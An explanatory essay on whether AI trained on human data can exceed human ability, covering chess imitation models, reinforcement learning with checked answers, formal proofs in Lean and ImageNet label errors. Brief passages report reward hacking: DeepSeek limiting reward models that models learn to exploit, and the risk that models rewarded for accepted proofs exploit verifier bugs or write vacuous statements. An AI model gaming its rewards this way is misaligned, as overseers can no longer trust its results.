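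The chess evidence for this explanation is thin. Positions that common are mostly openings and endgames, and there were only three models. A network this small, working from text without a board, may also be unable to play much above a 1500 rating, whatever games it learns from. That would explain why the 1000 and 1300 models ended up at about the same level.

Diversity alone can't be enough for a model to beat the players it copied, since human play is varied at every level. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, the best current predictor of human moves, matches only 57.1% of them. Some of that variety comes from players choosing different good moves, and a model gains nothing by picking the most popular one.

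Larger models provide better evidence about stronger players. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024; a different Zhang) describes Allie, a model trained on 91 million human games from Lichess. Allie takes a rating and predicts how a player of that strength would move. The team tested several versions in 7,483 games against people. A version that imitated players of its opponents' strength and sampled its moves performed at a rating of 2136 against opponents rated about 2500. Imitating a 2500-rated player and always taking the top move raised this to 2260, but that version still lost 75% of its games against players above 2400.

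Allie closed the gap when the team added a tree search, which averaged 50 simulations per move and used more of them in positions where a person would think for longer. With the search, Allie performed at 2528 against opponents of the same level as before. All of its training data was human, but the search relied on Allie's predictions of who would win, which it had learned from the results of games. Allie therefore had an outcome signal as well as moves to copy, and even then it only matched these players.

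Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a 210-million-parameter model on 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. Playing its top move without search, the model reached a rating of 1837. That rating is on Stockfish's scale, which doesn't match Lichess's, so we can't tell whether the model surpassed the weakest players it copied, but it is far below what programs can reach. Badanin mentions an earlier network of similar size that learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves and reached a Lichess rating of 2895, also without search. The different scales rule out an exact comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that imitating people limited Badanin's model more than its size did. This fits Silver and Sutton's claim that human signals "usually" impose a ceiling, though the ceiling can be higher than the level of the people who supplied them.

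Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it is not evidence that a model can produce solutions that a human expert could not devise.

### Choosing and combining experts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the experts it imitates. One of them, skill denoising, averages out the experts' mistakes. The researchers tested it with invented facts about fictional people and places, so that a language model could not already know the answers. Each simulated expert knew 20% of the facts and had a random wrong belief about each of the rest. A model trained on text from 100 of these experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it took its most probable answer, because about 20 experts agree on the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 give many different wrong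 ones. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, it was right only about as often as a single expert.

Skill selection works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of questions about codes, and a cryptographer has the opposite scores. Each is right 60% of the time over an equal mix. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that samples from what it has learned is right

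0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

or 84% of the time, without any lowering of the temperature. Proposition 1 doesn't apply, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. If the lawyer wrote most of the text about codes and the cryptographer most of the text about law, in the same proportions, the model would be right only 36% of the time.

In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. A model trained on text from enough experts came close to perfect accuracy when the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. Abreu and colleagues consider this approach more realistic than denoising, because people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions.

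In skill generalisation, a model answers a question that none of its sources could. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, but naming the birthplace of the book's author takes both facts. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the individual facts, along with 80,000 examples that combined facts known to a single expert. It learned the individual facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Training on more varied wordings of the individual facts raised this to 37%. When the model first wrote out the intermediate step, such as the author's name, its accuracy passed 60%. Combining knowledge is therefore possible, but even in this simple setting it was much harder than picking the right source.

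Abreu and colleagues say their taxonomy does not cover "skill discovery". They don't define the term, but it presumably includes finding something that can't be put together from what the sources knew, as AlphaGo Zero did when it found a new corner variation.

### Hidden patterns and unspoken knowledge

An earlier essay, *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023), lists five mechanisms, three of which (noise, specialisation and interpolation) correspond roughly to the taxonomy. The fourth is that a computer may have better priors, meaning starting assumptions about what patterns to expect. Suppose astronomers had recorded the positions of Venus for years without noticing a cycle in them. A model trained on their records might find the cycle while learning to predict the next entry. It would then give the right position when asked to continue the observation log, but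 if asked directly where Venus will be in June, it would repeat the astronomers' mistaken answer, because that is how people answer such questions. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people in this way.

The fifth mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain it. People can often recognise a strong move in Go or a persuasive paragraph that they couldn't have come up with themselves, so a model that learns to predict their judgements can search for one. Cunningham's example is a system trained on people's evaluations of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though Cunningham warns that the human writers may not have been trying to meet the raters' criteria. The system also learned from ratings, so it is an example of a model surpassing human signals, but not through imitation alone.

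Cunningham also separates several meanings of "superhuman". An AI's errors may be smaller than people's average error, the error of their averaged answer, or the best single person's error. Transcendence is the last of these. The most demanding standard is to do better than whoever gives the best answer to each question. In the example of the opening and endgame players, the model gets every position right, but it doesn't meet this standard because one of the two players also gets each position right. Cunningham argues that reducing noise and combining specialists can't meet it, and that an AI would need interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. This is the relevant standard for Silver and Sutton's argument, which concerns strategies that no person appreciates, and the chess models don't come near it.

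The standard makes little sense for some tasks. Cunningham points out that a sentence means roughly what people take it to mean, so a computer can hardly understand it better than everyone else. The computer can only be more consistent, or agree with expert readers more often than an amateur does.

### Contradictory answers in training text

Language models train on text that often contains both right and wrong answers to the same question. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested which answers they favour by training small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

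Krestnikov measured a model's preference as the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to that solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50%. With random errors, the largest of the four main models (86 million parameters) gave it 59.0%. The three smaller models gave it less than 50%, partly because they spread probability over solutions that never appeared in the training data. With the consistent false rules, no model preferred the correct solution. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and was closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The largest model did prefer the correct solution, at 55.6%, with a different false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. Krestnikov has no tested explanation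 for this exception.

Researchers usually compare the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Krestnikov criticises this method because it makes the preference for the correct answer look much larger. By that measure, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten wrong ones, the right answer wins every comparison by 50% to 5%, even though the model only reproduces frequencies.

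This is a fair objection to the measurement, but the same arithmetic makes a low temperature useful. A model that takes its top answer will be right in this example, even though it gives correct answers no more probability overall than wrong ones. If all the errors follow one rule, they produce the same wrong answer for a given problem, and the top answer is about as likely to be wrong as right. Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem of learnable errors. In models with 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell from 5 points above 50% to 7 points below it when the model could learn which wrong answer went with which problem.

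Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the result supports the idea of denoising but does not show transcendence.

An imitator can also do worse than its sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that a model trained on error-free text would still make errors. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%. The propositions about chess avoid this problem by assuming unlimited data.

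### Predicting text and writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) makes a more ambitious argument against a human ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. GPTs, the language models behind ChatGPT, are trained to predict the next piece of a text, and Yudkowsky argues that this can require more intelligence than writing the text did.

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, and one line reads "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model predicting the line from left to right has to factor 8633. With primes of several hundred digits, the multiplication is still easy for a computer, but no published method can do the factoring in a practical amount of time. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to manage it. Text can therefore be harder to predict than to produce, so the training task keeps rewarding improvement past the writer's level.

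Much ordinary text has the same property. A scientific paper describes an experiment and then gives results that its authors could not have predicted. Yudkowsky adds that a model trained on human mistakes has to predict them, which is harder than making them. An actress can know someone well enough to reproduce that person's errors without being prone to them herself.

Most of the critics accept that human ability does not limit how well the task can be done, but deny that we can infer from this what a trained model will learn. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human ratings, made the point with a version of rock paper scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly would mean breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games has not learned to do that, and we learn nothing interesting about the program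 from the difficulty of perfect play.

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict people or *by* predicting them. One could ask a model how a news story will turn out, or have it predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second approach gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano expected models to become much smarter than people in the limit, but thought AI could transform the world well before then, while copied human reasoning still mattered.

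Jan Kulveit, another critic, doubted that a model would usually gain by learning to predict errors without reproducing the process behind them, because random errors are close to unpredictable and the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that caused it. The chess models fit this description well. They spread probability over the various mistakes that individual players make, and when most players fall for the same tempting move, the models give that move the highest probability.

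Even perfect prediction wouldn't be enough to produce better play, because sampling from a perfect predictor of the experts' moves gives their average performance (Proposition 1). Yudkowsky's actress may know far more chess than the amateur she is portraying, but she will still make the amateur's moves. Someone has to draw on the additional ability, for example by sampling at a low temperature or adding a search.

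A commenter called titotal imagined a future GPT trained on every human chess game, and argued that Stockfish would easily beat it because the GPT would learn how people play, while Stockfish is built to win. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that if the game records named the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when given a record that began with a win for White. That seems doubtful for human games, because a win for White is also evidence that Black made mistakes, so the model could predict ordinary moves for White and a blunder by Black. Allie's results favour titotal here, since it didn't play at a 2500 level when asked for the moves of a player with that rating.

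A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong thought that its title and conclusion claimed more than its argument supported. The reviewer preferred a shorter post that answered the question *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* with a plain no, and called the case of a model trained only to predict human text "academic in 2024", since companies were by then also using AI-generated data, human ratings and other kinds of training.

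## Mathematics: human solutions or checked answers

Language models first learned mathematics much as the chess models learned chess, by copying people, in this case from worked solutions. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own solution and a program called a verifier checks the result and sets the reward, without a person judging it. In the simplest version, the verifier gives 1 if the model's final answer matches a known one and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, it runs the model's code against a set of tests.

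A worked solution gives the model a target for every step, while a checked answer only shows whether the whole attempt succeeded. A model trained on checked answers can therefore find its own method. It can also get the full reward for a solution in which two mistakes cancel out, because this kind of verifier doesn't check the reasoning.

### Reinforcing the better attempts

A popular way of turning these scores into training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts with each other. The model writes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ. The program then calculates the attempt's advantage:

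Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the text of right attempts more probable and that of wrong ones less probable, each in proportion to its advantage. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question.

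Two brakes keep one lucky group from changing the model too much. Let ρ be an attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. The training objective, averaged over the attempts, is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − βD

where "clip" means that values of ρ outside the range count as its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding any further increase once a right attempt has become 20% more probable. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

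### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method in 2025 to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipping the usual stage of training on worked solutions. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives much the same reason as Silver and Sutton, that copying human thinking caps a model's performance and keeps it from finding better ways of reasoning. DeepSeek told the model only to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and used a small set of rules to check the format.

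The team tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Its average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. During training the model began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, although the reward wasn't based on any of these habits. The extra length clearly helped, since the scores and the length of the solutions both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt late in training.

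The "Zero" in the name is slightly misleading. The model started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already learned from a huge amount of human text, so its training history is closer to AlphaGo Master's than to AlphaGo Zero's. The result shows that a model pretrained on human text can improve greatly without further human solutions, but not how well it would have done without that pretraining.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one solution, since nothing in its reward discouraged this. For R1, the model meant for general use, DeepSeek brought back human-style examples. It first trained the model on thousands of solutions written in a conversational style, then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance. DeepSeek accepted this because people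 prefer reasoning they can read, which is reasonable if the goal is to be useful to readers as well as correct.

DeepSeek also trained R1 on questions with no single correct answer, using reward models. It didn't use them for mathematics because it had found that a model learns to exploit them during long training. Even for general questions, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps could lead to reward hacking.

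### Proofs and AlphaProof

Comparing final answers works when the correct answer is short and already known. Research mathematicians mostly want proofs, which a program can check only if every step is in a formal language. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. More than 700 people have contributed to Lean's main library, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can use.

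*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned by writing proofs in Lean and checking whether Lean accepted them. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated about 100 million more.

Nature Asia reports that the AlphaProof team had a program translate 80 million mathematical statements into Lean to get enough practice problems. None of these needed a known proof, because Lean can check any proof AlphaProof finds. Translation errors do little harm in practice problems, since a mistranslated statement is usually still a well-defined problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program called AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems, which Nature Asia equates with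 a silver medal.

### What people still provide

Both systems still depended on people, but for different things. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods into five levels by who supplies the rewards and who supplies the tasks.

| Level | Source of the reward | Example in mathematics | What people still provide during training |
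|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A human answer or judgement for each item | DeepSeek-R1-Zero's known answers | An answer for every new question |
| L1 | A reusable judge based on human standards | A model that marks written proofs for rigour | The standards, and examples of applying them |
| L2 | The model's own confidence or agreement, or an observable result | Lean accepting AlphaProof's proofs | Most of the problems |
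| L3 | Often the same as L2, but the system also finds or creates tasks | One model setting problems for another | Broad goals and limits |
| L4 | Rewards, tasks and model develop together | An idealised case | Intentions, safety limits and independent checks |

Yang and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answer key at L0, the bottom of the ladder, because someone has to supply an answer before the model can practise on a new question, even though no person marked its work. Training on worked solutions belongs at L0 too, and a weakness of the ladder is that it puts both on the same level. A known answer constrains only the last line the model writes, rather than every line as a worked solution does, so it leaves the model far more room to outperform the person who supplied it.

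Yang and colleagues say explicitly that the ladder's levels do not measure reliability, so a reward at a higher level isn't necessarily more accurate. Some L2 methods reward a model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agree on, which reinforces any mistake the attempts share. Lean's acceptance of a proof is also at L2 and is much better evidence of correctness. Yang and colleagues also classify each source of supervision separately, so one training run can use several levels, as R1 did.

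### New ability or better odds

Did rewarding right answers teach these models to solve new problems, or only to solve more reliably the ones they could already solve now and then? Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by allowing models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

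1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model (the model before this training) solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2%. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can only solve the first.

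Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than the trained model at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

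Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. On a set of school-level questions, the base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On AIME, it had one for 5 out of 6, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny.

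On this account, the training resembles lowering a chess model's temperature, since both make better use of what the model learned from people. But lowering the temperature doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong, while a verifier rewards the right answer even if the model gives it only 2% of the time. So even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, training on checked answers can correct shared errors that combining human answers would leave in place.

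They also found that a smaller model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Copying a stronger teacher gave it abilities that trial and error had not given a comparable model. This result counts against the view that imitation always limits a model more than trial and error does, although the teacher had learned partly by trial and error.

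There is a mathematical reason to expect some limit. As the GRPO example showed, the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal proof that no method in this family can make progress if the base model cannot produce any correct answers. The proof still allows for gradual progress, in which a model practises on problems it sometimes solves and what it learns helps it solve harder ones.

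Several later studies suggest that this does happen. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, an experiment whose researchers argued that longer training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model failed to solve in extensive sampling. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looked only at problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve some of them, including some from a benchmark it hadn't trained on. The researchers attribute the fall in pass@256 to too much training on problems the model can already solve. When they trained only on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

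This is the best reply to Yue and colleagues because it explains their result as well as contradicting their conclusion. But it can't quite prove that the ability was new. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the "unsolvable" problems may just have been very hard for it.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looked for new abilities inside a model and found 13 internal patterns of activity that had no measurable link with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. This is weaker evidence, since a new pattern might just be a tidier way of doing something the model could already do.

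The survey concludes that the training mostly improves selection when the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Models may learn to combine skills from their earlier training, but how far they can learn completely new ones is still unclear. Yue and colleagues, who tested fairly small models, also thought that much more training, or longer interaction with an environment, might lead to new skills.

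The dispute matters less than it seems to for the question of a human ceiling. Suppose a base model could prove an open conjecture once in 10,000 attempts. Without a verifier, nobody would find the proof among the 9,999 failures, and few people would pay for that many attempts. Training that raised the success rate to one in two would give mathematicians a proof that none of them had, even if the training only made an existing ability more reliable.

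### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematics problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly 9% of the total. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average amount of computing used at about three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro.

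These were open problems, so there was no human solution to copy or answer key to check against. The results are the clearest sign so far that a system first trained on human text can go beyond what people have worked out. They don't settle the dispute about training, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe how the model learned.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to updating a citation (the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文*, 2026).

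*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena blog for mathematicians learning Lean, points out that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did. Lean should catch a sign error, because the faulty step will not compile.

### Errors in the enormous theorem

People make such errors too, including in work that experts have relied on for decades. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles, totalling around 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete version in Lean, 43.1 million lines long, which its staff had produced in 24 days by directing dozens of AI agents.

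The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes most of them as minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions, but lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) says that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

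A system trained to reproduce the published proofs would have learned these errors, while one whose proofs had to pass Lean's checks had to find a way around them. The mathematicians still had the right theorem, and their papers were excellent evidence for it, though the reasoning in them was somewhat unreliable. Axiom's agents also had those papers to work from, so they were checking and repairing human work rather than replacing it.

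### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to check that the statement is the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a one-line attempt to state this in Lean that uses "natural numbers" instead. Lean accepts that version as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

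That mistake is fairly safe, because the resulting statement is false and can't be proved. Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. For example, any claim about all numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3 has a valid proof, because there are no such numbers, but the theorem has no content. Rewarding a model for accepted proofs does not discourage it from writing statements like this if it can choose its own wording.

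Sometimes the Lean code proves something other than the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state that result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formal versions were finished. But a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main result.

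Checking the statement can take a lot of work. For the classification, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem says, and Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no infinite family. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. If one of the 26 were badly defined, the true group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. This is decent evidence, but a definition that was too broad could let extra groups onto the list without making the theorem false.

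A correct formal proof doesn't guarantee the written one either. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof that came with OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can quietly change a faulty argument until it compiles. The theorem still holds if Lean has accepted a proof of the right statement, but readers of the written argument can't assume that Lean has checked it.

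Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and mathematicians resolve such ambiguities every day, mostly successfully. It is a good reason to keep people checking translations, but not to distrust every translation.

The verifier itself can have faults. In 2026, Lean's developers dealt with a soundness bug, which can let a program accept an invalid proof. Such bugs are rare, but training a model to get proofs past Lean would reward it for finding one.

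### Does anyone care, and can anyone follow it?

Lean accepts any correct proof, whether the theorem is trivial or important. A computer could prove a new theorem every second by adding pairs of 40-digit numbers that nobody has added before. OpenAI's results are interesting largely because people had already judged the problems worth solving.

Some mathematicians object to the work altogether. 金融界 reports that a group whose name translates as the Human Mathematics Association complained the day after the October release that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work. The group called publishing more than 700 papers at once a show of power, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared the group's statement.

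Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who build formal mathematics, support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, but are alarmed by calls to do it as fast as possible. They write that doing it badly would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage.

The results are already difficult to read. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also from 2026, has 13 million lines, and Xena describes running out of memory while compiling it, before Anthropic lent a far larger machine. OpenAI's manuscripts are in ordinary mathematical English, but a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon describes most of them as hard to read even for experts. The comment predicts that people will eventually understand the proofs, fix them where necessary and write clearer versions, but that this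 will take time.

AI can help with some of that. The same comment mentions someone who asked Anthropic's Claude for a better-written version of one paper and got it. OpenAI has promised clearer writing in future releases and funding for workshops on understanding the major results. But Lean accepts any valid proof, however unreadable, so a company that wants to train a model to explain its proofs will have to find out what readers think of them.

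## Image and text labels: scoring against a human answer key

Lean can check a proof without human input, but no program can independently check what a photograph shows. Developers therefore score a system that names objects in pictures by comparing its answers with answers that people gave earlier. This works well while the system makes far more mistakes than those people did. Once it makes about as many mistakes as they did, a mismatch may mean that either the system or the answer key is wrong, and developers can't tell which from the score alone.

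### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet is a huge collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Researchers most often use the part from an annual contest. This part has 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images, and 50,000 more that usually serve as the test. Each image has one label.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the dataset's makers labeled images. They searched the web for a category, such as "whippet", and showed the resulting images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers read a definition of the category and said whether each image contained an example of it, whatever else was in the picture. An image got the label if a convincing majority said yes.

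The workers only confirmed or rejected a label that came from a web search, without saying for themselves what the picture showed. A photograph of a desk with a computer, a mouse and a mug could be labelled "desk" or "mouse" depending on which search found it, and a system that named one of the other objects would be marked wrong.

The makers checked 1,500 of the contest's images and found five errors, an accuracy of 99.7%. But people who start from a label can easily agree with a wrong one. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can hardly tell from the Saharan species. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) confirmed the species in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

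### Beating one person in 2015

The contest allowed five guesses per image and counted the image as right if any guess matched the label. To measure how well people did, the organisers had two annotators try it. The first got 5.1% of the images wrong, while GoogLeNet, Google's 2014 system, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. The second got 12.0% wrong, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet on that second set of images.

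According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, the 5.1% error rate that became "human level" came from 1,500 images that the first annotator labelled after practising on a few hundred others. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the labelling program, describes the figure as the best annotators' result "after a lot of training".

In February 2015, a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94%, which was 0.16 percentage points lower than the person's. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) presents this as the first published case of a system surpassing people on the contest, and Microsoft announced that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify these objects. But the person labeled only 1,500 images, so their error rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and luck could easily have produced the 0.16-point gap.

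The paper's claim was more cautious than the announcement's. The paper warns that the result doesn't mean machines see better than people in general. Human errors came mainly from fine distinctions, such as those among 120 dog breeds, and from not knowing that a category existed. An annotator can see a dog clearly and still mislabel it because they have never heard of the breed.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better answer key. Three of them spent three months marking 182,597 model answers right or wrong. The answers came from 72 models and covered about 40,000 images. An image could now have several right answers, and 18.2% of the ImageNet images did. The team also wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge about difficult breeds.

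Five team members then studied the categories and labelled 1,000 ImageNet images. They scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, while the best model available in 2020 scored 95.5%. All five outscored the early 2015 models by 3 to 9 percentage points. They had helped write the key, which gave them an advantage, but the top scorer had not seen any of the test images before. The 2015 claim therefore held for one person's score on one key, but not for people who had learned the categories thoroughly.

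The same five people also labelled images from a second test set, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had built for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by following the original process as closely as they could. Recht and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new set. Under Shankar and colleagues' more generous scoring, the models still lost 5 to 8 points, while each person's score changed by about a point at most. So a model can reach human level on one set of images and fall below it on another that people find no harder.

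### How many labels are wrong?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular collections of images, text and sound for wrong labels. For each collection, they had a model predict the labels, estimated how often labellers confused each pair of categories, and flagged the items whose labels were least plausible given the model's predictions. Five workers then looked at each flagged item (or, in the largest collections, each of a sample of flagged items). The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

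"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimates that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average, from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. In ImageNet, workers checked the labels that a program had flagged and rejected 2,916, or 5.8% of all test labels. Experts then examined a sample of the images that the program had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which suggests a total near 20%. The total falls to about 9% if it excludes images where the label was right but a second label was also right.

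Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 models almost unchanged. But when Northcutt and colleagues scored the models only on images with corrected labels, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model, fell from 1st place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. Their method may have exaggerated the reversal, because they used ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, to flag the images and generate suggested corrections. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

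Other studies found that models had learned the answer key's quirks. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that in nearly a third of images with several objects, the label did not name the object that people thought most likely to be the main one. Models still predicted the label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled the test, producing 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. Judged by the new labels, the best recent models were more accurate than the original labels, which means the original key marked some of their correct answers wrong.

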